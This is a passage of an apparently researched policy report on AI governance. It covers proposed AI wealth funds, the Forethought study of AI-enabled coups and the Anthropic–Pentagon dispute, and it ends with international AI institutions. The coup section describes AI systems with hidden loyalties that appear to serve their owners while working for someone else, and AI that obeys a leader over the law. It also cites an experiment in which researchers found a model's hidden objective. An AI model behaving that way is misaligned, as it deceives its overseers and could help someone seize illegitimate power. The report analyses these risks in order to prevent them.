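| Anthropic's fund | Voluntary, with discretionary additions | Equity | Non-profits or "specific populations" | Stockholder approval, then 50% increases in value |

Equity gives the public something long before a company earns a windfall. Ignoring taxes and assuming a company paid out all its profits, a 5% stake would yield more than the illustrative windfall function until annual profits reached about $1.5 trillion. Above that point the clause would yield more. At the $2.34 trillion profit used in the earlier example, it would provide about $244.5 billion, compared with $117 billion from the stake. A 5% stake is therefore better for the public in an ordinary boom, but much worse in the extreme case the clause was meant for. The 50% stake in S. 4825 would yield more than the clause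 at every level of profit, if it survived in court and did not drive investment away.

### What the move to national funds lost

O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a private pledge partly because a national tax would mostly benefit the country that levied it. The American plans have that limitation. If AI replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, their government will have no large AI company whose shares it can tax, and a fund for Americans will not help them.

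The global version lost because it offered American voters little, and its other beneficiaries, such as people in the Philippines, cannot vote for US senators. Divided among about 8.2 billion people, $350 billion a year comes to roughly $43 each. That is two weeks' income for somebody living on $3 a day, but an American voter would be giving up about $1,000 to receive it. Unlike the windfall clause, a national fund has beneficiaries who can campaign for it and a government that can enforce it.

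A national fund could send part of its returns abroad, though the debate in Washington has been about payments to Americans. Other governments have invested in AI for different purposes. The Congressional Research Service describes a £500 million British fund, launched in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, and Chinese government funds that have backed the country's AI companies for more than a decade. Countries without a strong AI industry gain little from either approach.

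Anthropic's fund might preserve some of the global aim, though it leaves the choice of beneficiaries to a single company. Anthropic has not restricted the fund to Americans, and its president, Daniela Amodei, told AP in May that she wanted people around the world to share in the prosperity from AI.

The change also gave up the advantage of agreeing before anyone knew who would win. By 2026 investors could price each percentage point of OpenAI, and a 5% stake would immediately cost them tens of billions of dollars. But the public would no longer have to wait for an event that might never happen.

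### Objections and replies

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the free-market Cato Institute, objects to the state being both shareholder and regulator. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, he compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams and warns that it could favour companies it part-owns over their competitors.

The same conflict could weaken safety rules. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, a rule that lowered AI companies' value by 10% would cost it $700 billion and reduce the annual allowance by $35 billion, or about $100 per American. The government would have to weigh that immediate loss against a safety benefit that might be impossible to prove.

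Sanders would reply that ownership is a way to regulate, because the commission could stop harmful decisions from inside a company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes, their benefits for democracy as well as for the budget. A more cautious answer is to hold shares without a say in management. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without a board seat. This reduces political interference, but it gives up the veto Sanders wants and leaves the government with the same financial interest in high share prices.

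Another worry is that public ownership would commit the government to rescuing AI companies. The Congressional Research Service noted that canals, railways and the early internet all attracted excessive investment before markets fell, and that the wider public may bear some of the costs of such a crash. S. 4825 would ban using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still find the money elsewhere, and people who relied on the fund's yearly payment would have reason to ask for a bailout. OpenAI's version would spread the risk across more companies. Many pension savers would suffer in a crash even without a public fund, because eight large companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

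The companies might also be buying political protection. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. This is plausible for OpenAI because, as Ziady reported, the White House had recently asked it to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. But the evidence is circumstantial. In the same week, Anthropic said the government had lifted export controls on its best models after negotiations, although the company had reportedly not offered a stake. A law that applied the same terms to every company would leave less room for favours than a private deal with the president.

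Some critics reject the comparison with oil. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Norway's and Alaska's. Alaska, for instance, already owned much of the land that held its oil, whereas private investors paid for the AI companies. Sanders's answer, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, is that AI was built on the work of millions of writers, artists, scientists and others. That is a reasonable case for some public claim, but it doesn't explain why the claim should be 50%, or why only Americans should hold it when the companies trained their models on work from many countries.

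### After the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. That removes one obstacle to the Sanders bill, S. 4825, which Roll Call had judged unlikely to pass under the Republicans. But the bill will expire with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Sanders plans several AI bills for the new year and that Trump could veto anything Congress passes.

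Public ownership does not seem to be Sanders's first priority. After the election, he called in *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough* for a moratorium on new data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. He also promised direct payments of $3,000 per person in working-class families, funded by a 5% wealth tax on billionaires rather than by the wealth fund. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", and HotNews.ro, citing Axios, reported that he would reintroduce a bill to pause advanced AI. A pause would probably work against the wealth fund by lowering the value of the shares it holds.

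The White House has left open the idea of taking stakes in AI companies. When *TIME* asked Trump in the autumn about doing so with OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might". He said much the same about the chip company Nvidia in late November, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). The Cato Institute counted federal stakes in 41 companies, CBS News reported in December. The administration's priorities included chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. DeHaven said it had acquired the stakes without congressional approval, and he expects the Democrats to investigate them in 2027. No deal with OpenAI had yet been announced.

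These holdings show that the government can become a shareholder quickly when it wants to secure supplies, but they do not give any agency the job of passing AI profits on to citizens. The closest existing channel is the Trump Accounts programme of investment accounts for children. The National suggested that Musk could use it for his SpaceX shares. The Treasury was seeking to enrol up to 60 million children automatically.

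In the United States, as of December 2026, the sharing of AI gains is at step 3 on the scale of uptake. The Windfall Trust keeps people working on it, and Anthropic's fund could become a second, far richer private home for the idea if it starts making grants. S. 4825, which has not passed, would take the idea to steps 4 and 5 at once by creating a commission and a binding duty to hand over shares.

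## Why did AI-enabled power grabs at home have few sponsors before 2025?

The Sanders bill would give the federal government half the votes in large AI companies. Sanders means this as a check on the companies, but it would also give whoever runs the government more control over AI. In April 2025, the research non-profit Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examined how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Several people had named the danger before then, but hardly anyone had paid for work on it.

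### How AI could remove a check on rulers

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to carry out policies and workers have to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies almost never have them. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and to each soldier's expectation that the others will stay loyal too.

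If AI systems could fight, administer and work as well as people, a ruler could replace anyone who refused to cooperate. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. A plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a small force can win if the rest of the military stays out of the way. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

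The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion people working around the clock.

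Whether this labour would help a plotter depends on whom it obeys and who has access to it. The first risk factor in the report is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. Suppose a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. Some of them may then carry out an illegal order. Developers could make this mistake without bad intent, because it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal.

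The second risk factor is a hidden loyalty, meaning that an AI system would appear to serve its owner while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives at leading AI companies most likely to create one, though an official or a foreign government might also try. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, and the deception would have been easy to discover. They worry that it will become easier to conceal once AI does most of the work of building new AI, because fewer people will be watching.

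Detection may also improve if inspectors get enough access. In an experiment the report cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of top AI projects, and the leaders of each project could restrict the best models to themselves on security grounds. A short lead might also become much more valuable. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI software will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A four-month lead would then be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic.

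Davidson and colleagues expect AI development to become concentrated, which is probably the most disputable part of the report. Recent history only partly supports this. They acknowledge that the number of groups training expensive models rose from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly caught up with the leaders using relatively little computing power.

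A leader could also exploit exclusive access to AI without robot soldiers. AI could help a president win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and enforce the law selectively against opponents. This would be a faster version of the democratic backsliding that has already happened in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela.

### What companies and governments could do

The report's remedies set rules for using AI, enforce them technically and spread control among more people.

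| Danger | What companies could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to a leader | Train models to follow the law, and put limits on use into government contracts | Divide command of military AI so that no single person controls enough for a coup |
| Hidden loyalties | Give independent auditors access to models and training data; adopt security that binds executives too | Buy military AI from several suppliers |
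| Exclusive access | Disclose capabilities and share them with more people, including auditors | Build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive; avoid a single national AI project where possible |

Some of this work was already going on for other reasons. Companies had security teams to protect model weights from thieves, and safety researchers were studying how to detect goals that a model had picked up by accident. But Davidson and colleagues want security teams to restrain the chief executive, and a team that reports to the chief executive is badly placed to do so.

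The report accepts that there is a real risk that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards. But it argues that some safeguards can't be removed without the consent of several parties, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. It also relies on the idea behind the windfall clause, that even powerful people have a reason to support limits on everyone while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason is weaker for a chief executive who already expects to win than for one with four strong competitors.

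### The record before 2025

The basic worry was not new. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan wrote "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had often softened when a leader died and the successor lost faith in the system, and that new technology might prevent this. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

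In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". The Charter did not specify how much power was too much or who would decide. Dafoe's agenda, which warned about autonomous weapons, came out four months later. In it, he also named "robust totalitarianism" as an extreme risk from AI and asked researchers to study it.

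Lukas Finnveden, who later co-wrote the Forethought report, joined Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, would let a regime preserve its values indefinitely. Like Caplan, they focused more on how long a regime could last than on how a democracy might stop one of its own officials from establishing one. Maas's 2023 inventory still had no group of proposals for preventing a domestic power grab.

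The clearest exception to the lack of sponsors was the Future of Life Institute. Its 2024 call for proposals, described in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million. The institute expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $500,000, and it funded 13 projects. The British government had put £100 million, roughly thirty times as much, into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

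The call warned of governments "tyrannising with Orwellian surveillance", so its subject included the abuse of state power. But none of its 13 suggested topics mentioned coups, soldiers or the police. Most were about economic and corporate power. They included publicly run AI, open-source models, income redistribution and legal remedies for abuses by the AI industry.

The grants followed a similar pattern. CalMatters and The Markup, two American news organisations, received money to trace AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, received a grant to design a system for paying publishers whose data AI companies use. At least three projects came closer to the Forethought report's concerns. One would build an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, another would review the law on mass surveillance and emergency powers, and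 a third, by Formation Research, would forecast how a power structure might become permanent.

Research on corporate power had other backers as well. In European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* (2024), a group of European foundations offered fellowships of up to $70,000 to study AI and market power. Some work on AI and concentrated power was therefore funded before 2025. The gap was specifically in work on how somebody inside a democratic state or an AI company might use AI to seize control of the country.

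### Why sponsors may have stayed away

No funder seems to have publicly explained why it avoided the subject. Evidence supports some of the facts behind the usual explanations, but the claim that any of them changed a sponsor's mind is an inference.

One explanation is that the officials who would normally commission this research would also be suspects in it. A defence ministry can pay for protection against foreign hackers without accusing its own staff, but research on coups would have to treat the minister, the generals and the head of state as possible plotters. The report names heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. This motive for holding back is plausible but undocumented, and it can't explain why private foundations did so little or why legislatures, which would be among the first victims of a coup, were silent.

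The subject can also look partisan, because a warning that a president might misuse AI sounds like a warning about the current president. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, and although research on coups would be legal, a cautious foundation might prefer a topic that doesn't raise the question. The best evidence that people in the field feel this pressure is *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the Forethought report. She wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that tackle large global problems. The guide calls the topic "spicy" and suggests talking about "power concentration" rather than "power grabs" because it sounds less adversarial. But it appeared in 2025, so it is weak evidence about what funders were thinking in 2020.

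AI companies had their own reasons to be uncomfortable, since the report treats their chief executives as suspects and recommends limits on their access to their own models. Yet OpenAI helped to fund the windfall clause report and addressed the concentration of power in its own charter. Companies were evidently willing to discuss unwelcome ideas when the consequences were distant. I expect they would be less willing to pay for an auditor to check on the chief executive today, but that is again an inference.

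Organisations that defend democracy were the other obvious sponsors. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political freedom, devoted its 2023 report on the internet to the repressive power of AI, but the report dealt mainly with disinformation and censorship. Few people then expected AI that could replace an army. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Davidson and colleagues cite, put the median date for human-level AI between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. Democracy groups had little reason to prepare for something that distant when they had elections to monitor that year. This seems the best supported of the four explanations, though the link between the forecasts and any group's budget is still a guess.

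The people who did expect such AI worried mostly that AI systems would seize power for themselves, which Hadshar says is still the top-ranked problem at 80,000 Hours. They also had no detailed account of AI-enabled coups to show a funder until the Forethought report appeared.

### Is the danger unlikely, or already covered?

Potential sponsors may also have been right to give the idea low priority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, courts and legislatures will have time to adapt, and no company will suddenly gain a large workforce of superhuman AIs.

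80,000 Hours lists further reasons why power might stay widely distributed. AI may have limited persuasive power, or automating AI research may speed it up only slightly, so no developer gets far ahead. Would-be dictators might not trust AI enough to rely on it in a coup. Voters, the media and established institutions will fight to keep their power, provided they can see what is happening.

Constitutional lawyers, election officials and anti-corruption groups already cover much of the backsliding scenario, since a president who uses AI to prosecute opponents still needs judges to convict them. Another sceptical view is that their work is enough, but it is much less useful against a hidden loyalty in a military system, which a constitutional lawyer cannot find. Existing law is also written for human beings who carry out orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, but this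 protects nobody if they are replaced by machines that were not designed to refuse such orders.

Working on the problem could make it worse. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity might give ambitious people ideas or set off a race between rivals to seize power first. Stronger government oversight of AI companies could prevent a coup by a company executive but make it easier for a government official to stage one. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, even though it ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

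### What changed in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours published a short profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, based largely on the Forethought report, and later replaced it with a longer guide by Hadshar. Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations working to reduce the risk of extreme AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, which matches the Future of Life Institute's programme, though she said more money was available privately. Her estimate is informal, and she had a stake in the subject because she co-wrote the Forethought report, but her involvement also made her likely to know most of the people working on it.

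Those few dozen people are enough to put the proposal at step 3 on the scale of uptake, with a private home at Forethought and a few similar groups. No government seems to have given an agency the job of preventing AI-enabled coups.

AI companies have written rules of the kind the report recommended. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. It tells Claude to refuse even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life.

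These rules are a change from the single phrase in OpenAI's 2018 charter because the companies train their models to follow them. But each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them, and a model may not obey its training. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. A plotter with exclusive access would prefer a specialised model to the public one.

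According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then in September insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

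Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected that the government could buy Americans' personal data and use AI to compile it into profiles without a warrant, Tom's Hardware reported. He also argued that AI was not yet ready to control weapons by itself. Neither side presented the dispute as one about coups, but both restrictions bear directly on the Forethought scenarios, in which a ruler uses AI to watch opponents and replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

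Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it made under two separate laws. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary.

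That reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants suppliers to build in safeguards against coups. No contract would authorise a coup, but a plotter would probably claim to be acting legally, and the department would decide which tasks were authorised. Davidson and colleagues had hoped contract terms would be hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. But the Pentagon didn't need to change them, since it could stop buying from Anthropic and discourage others from buying from the company.

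The Forethought report's reasoning also gives some support to the Pentagon's side of the argument. If a company can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, its executives hold a power that voters never gave them, and the report counts such executives among the people most likely to attempt a power grab. Contract limits would be less open to this objection if Congress wrote them into law, because they would then bind every supplier equally and no company would have to defend them alone.

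In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, other AI companies will have a strong commercial reason to accept "all lawful uses" and leave the Pentagon to police itself.

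## Which international institutions were proposed, and which were built?

Criminals in one country can use an AI model trained in another to attack hospitals in a third, whose laws will not bind the company that built the model. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of international bodies to govern AI. By December 2026 governments had created some that study or discuss AI, but no worldwide body that could inspect a data centre or order a company to stop a training run.

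### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that governments might create. Its co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Allan Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
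|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Thin research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
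| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together with computing power and access to advanced models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing talent away from companies |

The Commission would be the easiest to set up, but Ho and colleagues doubted that it could reach a consensus. Research on the risks of advanced AI was far thinner than the climate research behind the IPCC's latest assessment, which had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Choosing members to represent every region might also mean including fewer people who understood the newest systems. Ho and colleagues thought a less formal panel might keep up better with the technology.

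The Governance Organisation could monitor compliance more or less intrusively. It could let states report on themselves, as the Paris climate agreement does, examine whether each country's regulation is good enough, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering, or send inspectors into facilities, as the IAEA does for nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. To encourage states to join, members could refuse to import AI from countries without certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards.

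Access to the Collaborative's technology could be another reward for accepting strict rules, but the most useful systems would often be the most dangerous to share. For example, an AI that can find weaknesses in a power grid for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review that Matthijs Maas co-wrote for the Legal Priorities Project, found 47 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, joint research, and sharing benefits. The review's summary has 16 entries under enforcement, one of which covers several rival plans for an international AI agency, but only three under scientific consensus. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered researchers $15,000 grants to design more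 global institutions. Governments set up a scientific panel, even though they had many enforcement plans to choose from.

### Belfield's plan to trade chips for inspections

Most of these plans gave states little reason to let inspectors in. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tried to solve that problem by tying inspection to the supply of advanced chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, borrowed the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states may not export nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. His plan would work as follows:

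1. Each country makes its companies report very large training runs, assess the risks beforehand and accept independent tests before release.
2. An International AI Agency agrees common standards for these national rules and checks that countries apply them.
3. The countries that produce advanced AI chips sign a Secure Chips Agreement, which lets them sell large quantities only to countries the agency has found compliant.
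4. A country that breaks the rules loses its supply until it complies again.

Belfield thought this could work because few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes. A chip registry could start with reports from six companies. Countries also could not get around it by stockpiling, because chips fall behind the state of the art within a few years.

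The agency could look for unreported training runs without reading a company's code. For example, it could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be busy with such a run, but the delay doesn't show what the chip is computing. The timing of a reply can also reveal a smuggled chip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

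Belfield acknowledged that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. An agency that watched only the largest training runs would then miss many companies able to build such a model.

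Belfield also recognised that countries might resent a system that allows only some of them to have advanced chips. He expected the agency to begin with American allies and without China, which would leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected. His reasons were the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger at existing chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

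The United Nations has built something close to the Commission on Frontier AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the 40 panel members came from more than 2,600 applicants and serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

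The panel must produce a report every year and may also write shorter briefs. It may not set rules, enforce standards or recommend particular policies. It covers only non-military AI, which excludes the robot soldiers that worry researchers on AI-enabled coups. Talks elsewhere in the UN will not address them soon, since diplomats have put off discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

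On paper, the AI panel is more independent than the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's key documents line by line, but no UN body reviews or approves the AI panel's findings. That should let the panel work faster and speak more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the reliability of AI systems (United Nations, 2026). That is a lot for 40 people to cover, and much broader than the extreme risks that interested Dafoe in 2018. The panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

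A panel that is independent of governments can still have ties to the industry. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The report is based on one outlet's investigation, and ties to donors do not prove that anyone changed a finding. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but disclosure alone will not reassure a government that already distrusts the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies wither when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

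The panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI policy with companies, academics and civil society. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with 163 countries taking part, and the next will be in New York in 2027. The Dialogue lets countries compare their approaches, but it has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

Together these bodies put expert assessment at step 4 on the scale of uptake. The panel has a mandate, and the UN's digital technology office runs its secretariat with help from two other UN agencies. Its finances are less clear, because the UN's description of the panel gives no budget. The UN as a whole is short of cash. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres proposed spending $3.3 billion in 2027, $40.8 million less than in 2026,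 and that the UN Secretariat has already lost 3,116 posts.

### American objections

The United States let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but that September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, President Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

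The administration objected to inspectors and binding rules, and also to a panel that can only publish reports, presumably because it expected the reports to lead to rules later.

A vote on 24 November suggests that the 2025 consensus has weakened. 72news.ru reported that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, and the co-sponsors included North Korea and Belarus. Some of the 57 opponents may have objected to Russia's sponsorship or wording rather than to the panel. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

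### The network of safety institutes

Several governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members compare methods and run joint tests of AI models. Each government pays for its own institute. The network is not based on a treaty, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model or a member to act on a bad result.

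Belfield hoped the network would grow into his International AI Agency. If all the institutes agreed on the best way to test for a danger and their governments then required that test at home, they would have created an international standard without negotiating a treaty. He also wanted the regular AI summits to agree on thresholds of unacceptable risk, with a permanent secretariat to check progress between meetings.

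The network has not taken that path so far. The 2025 Paris summit turned towards investment and innovation, and in December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the institutes' joint work fairly well, but it omits "safety" and does not suggest future enforcement. The network does part of the Governance Organisation's job, since common tests are a step towards common standards, but it does no monitoring.

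### Talks between the United States and China

The American administration that rejected global governance agreed to talk to China, its main rival. On 25 September 2026, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. China called it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely apart from the name. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

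Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the United States and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would include China, which is outside the network of safety institutes, in similar discussions.

To set up the incident channel, the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. As of 17 November, neither government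 had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Two days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend a 2024 promise by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say how anyone would check whether either military keeps the promise. China's account of the meeting also mentioned more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

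The dialogue has a mandate of sorts, but no published budget, staff or binding duties. It does not yet qualify as an institutional home.

### What nobody built

Only small funds resemble the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative and AI Safety Project. Current AI, which began in 2025 with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, pays for open data and tools that serve the public. It does not give poorer countries access to the most advanced models. Britain's safety institute leads the Alignment Project, which began the same year with £15 million from several countries and companies. It gives grants to safety researchers, who stay at their own institutions and have no guaranteed access to unreleased models. Neither fund has nearly enough money to train a frontier system.

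Belfield's International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement remain at step 2, as studied proposals. The policy closest to the Secure Chips Agreement was a US export rule issued in January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. The rule would have limited chip sales to most countries and relaxed the limits for buyers that met security conditions, but the United States wrote it alone, and no international agency would have checked compliance.

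| What exists | Closest proposal | Budget | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Commission on Frontier AI | Not stated | Set rules, prescribe policy or study military AI |
| Global Dialogue | A forum for political consensus | Not stated | Regulate or enforce |
| Network of safety institutes | The standard-setting part of the Governance Organisation | Members pay for their own institutes | Compel companies or members |
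| US–China dialogue | A bilateral US–China regime | Not stated | Nothing specified; no binding powers announced |

### Why assessment came before inspection

A scientific panel can do its work without the consent of the countries it studies. The General Assembly needed only a majority to appoint the members, and they can read published research whether or not the White House approves. Inspectors, however, have to enter buildings, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so an inspection agency would have much less to inspect if either government refused. The panel could therefore proceed despite American opposition, but Belfield's agency would be severely weakened by it.

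Governments also have more to lose from inspection. An inspector at a data centre might learn trade secrets or discover military work. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons to protect its trade secrets. Even so, states sometimes accept outside supervision. The European Commission's AI Office can investigate and fine AI companies across 27 countries. But those countries already shared a market, a court and a long history of making law together, and the United States and China share none of these.

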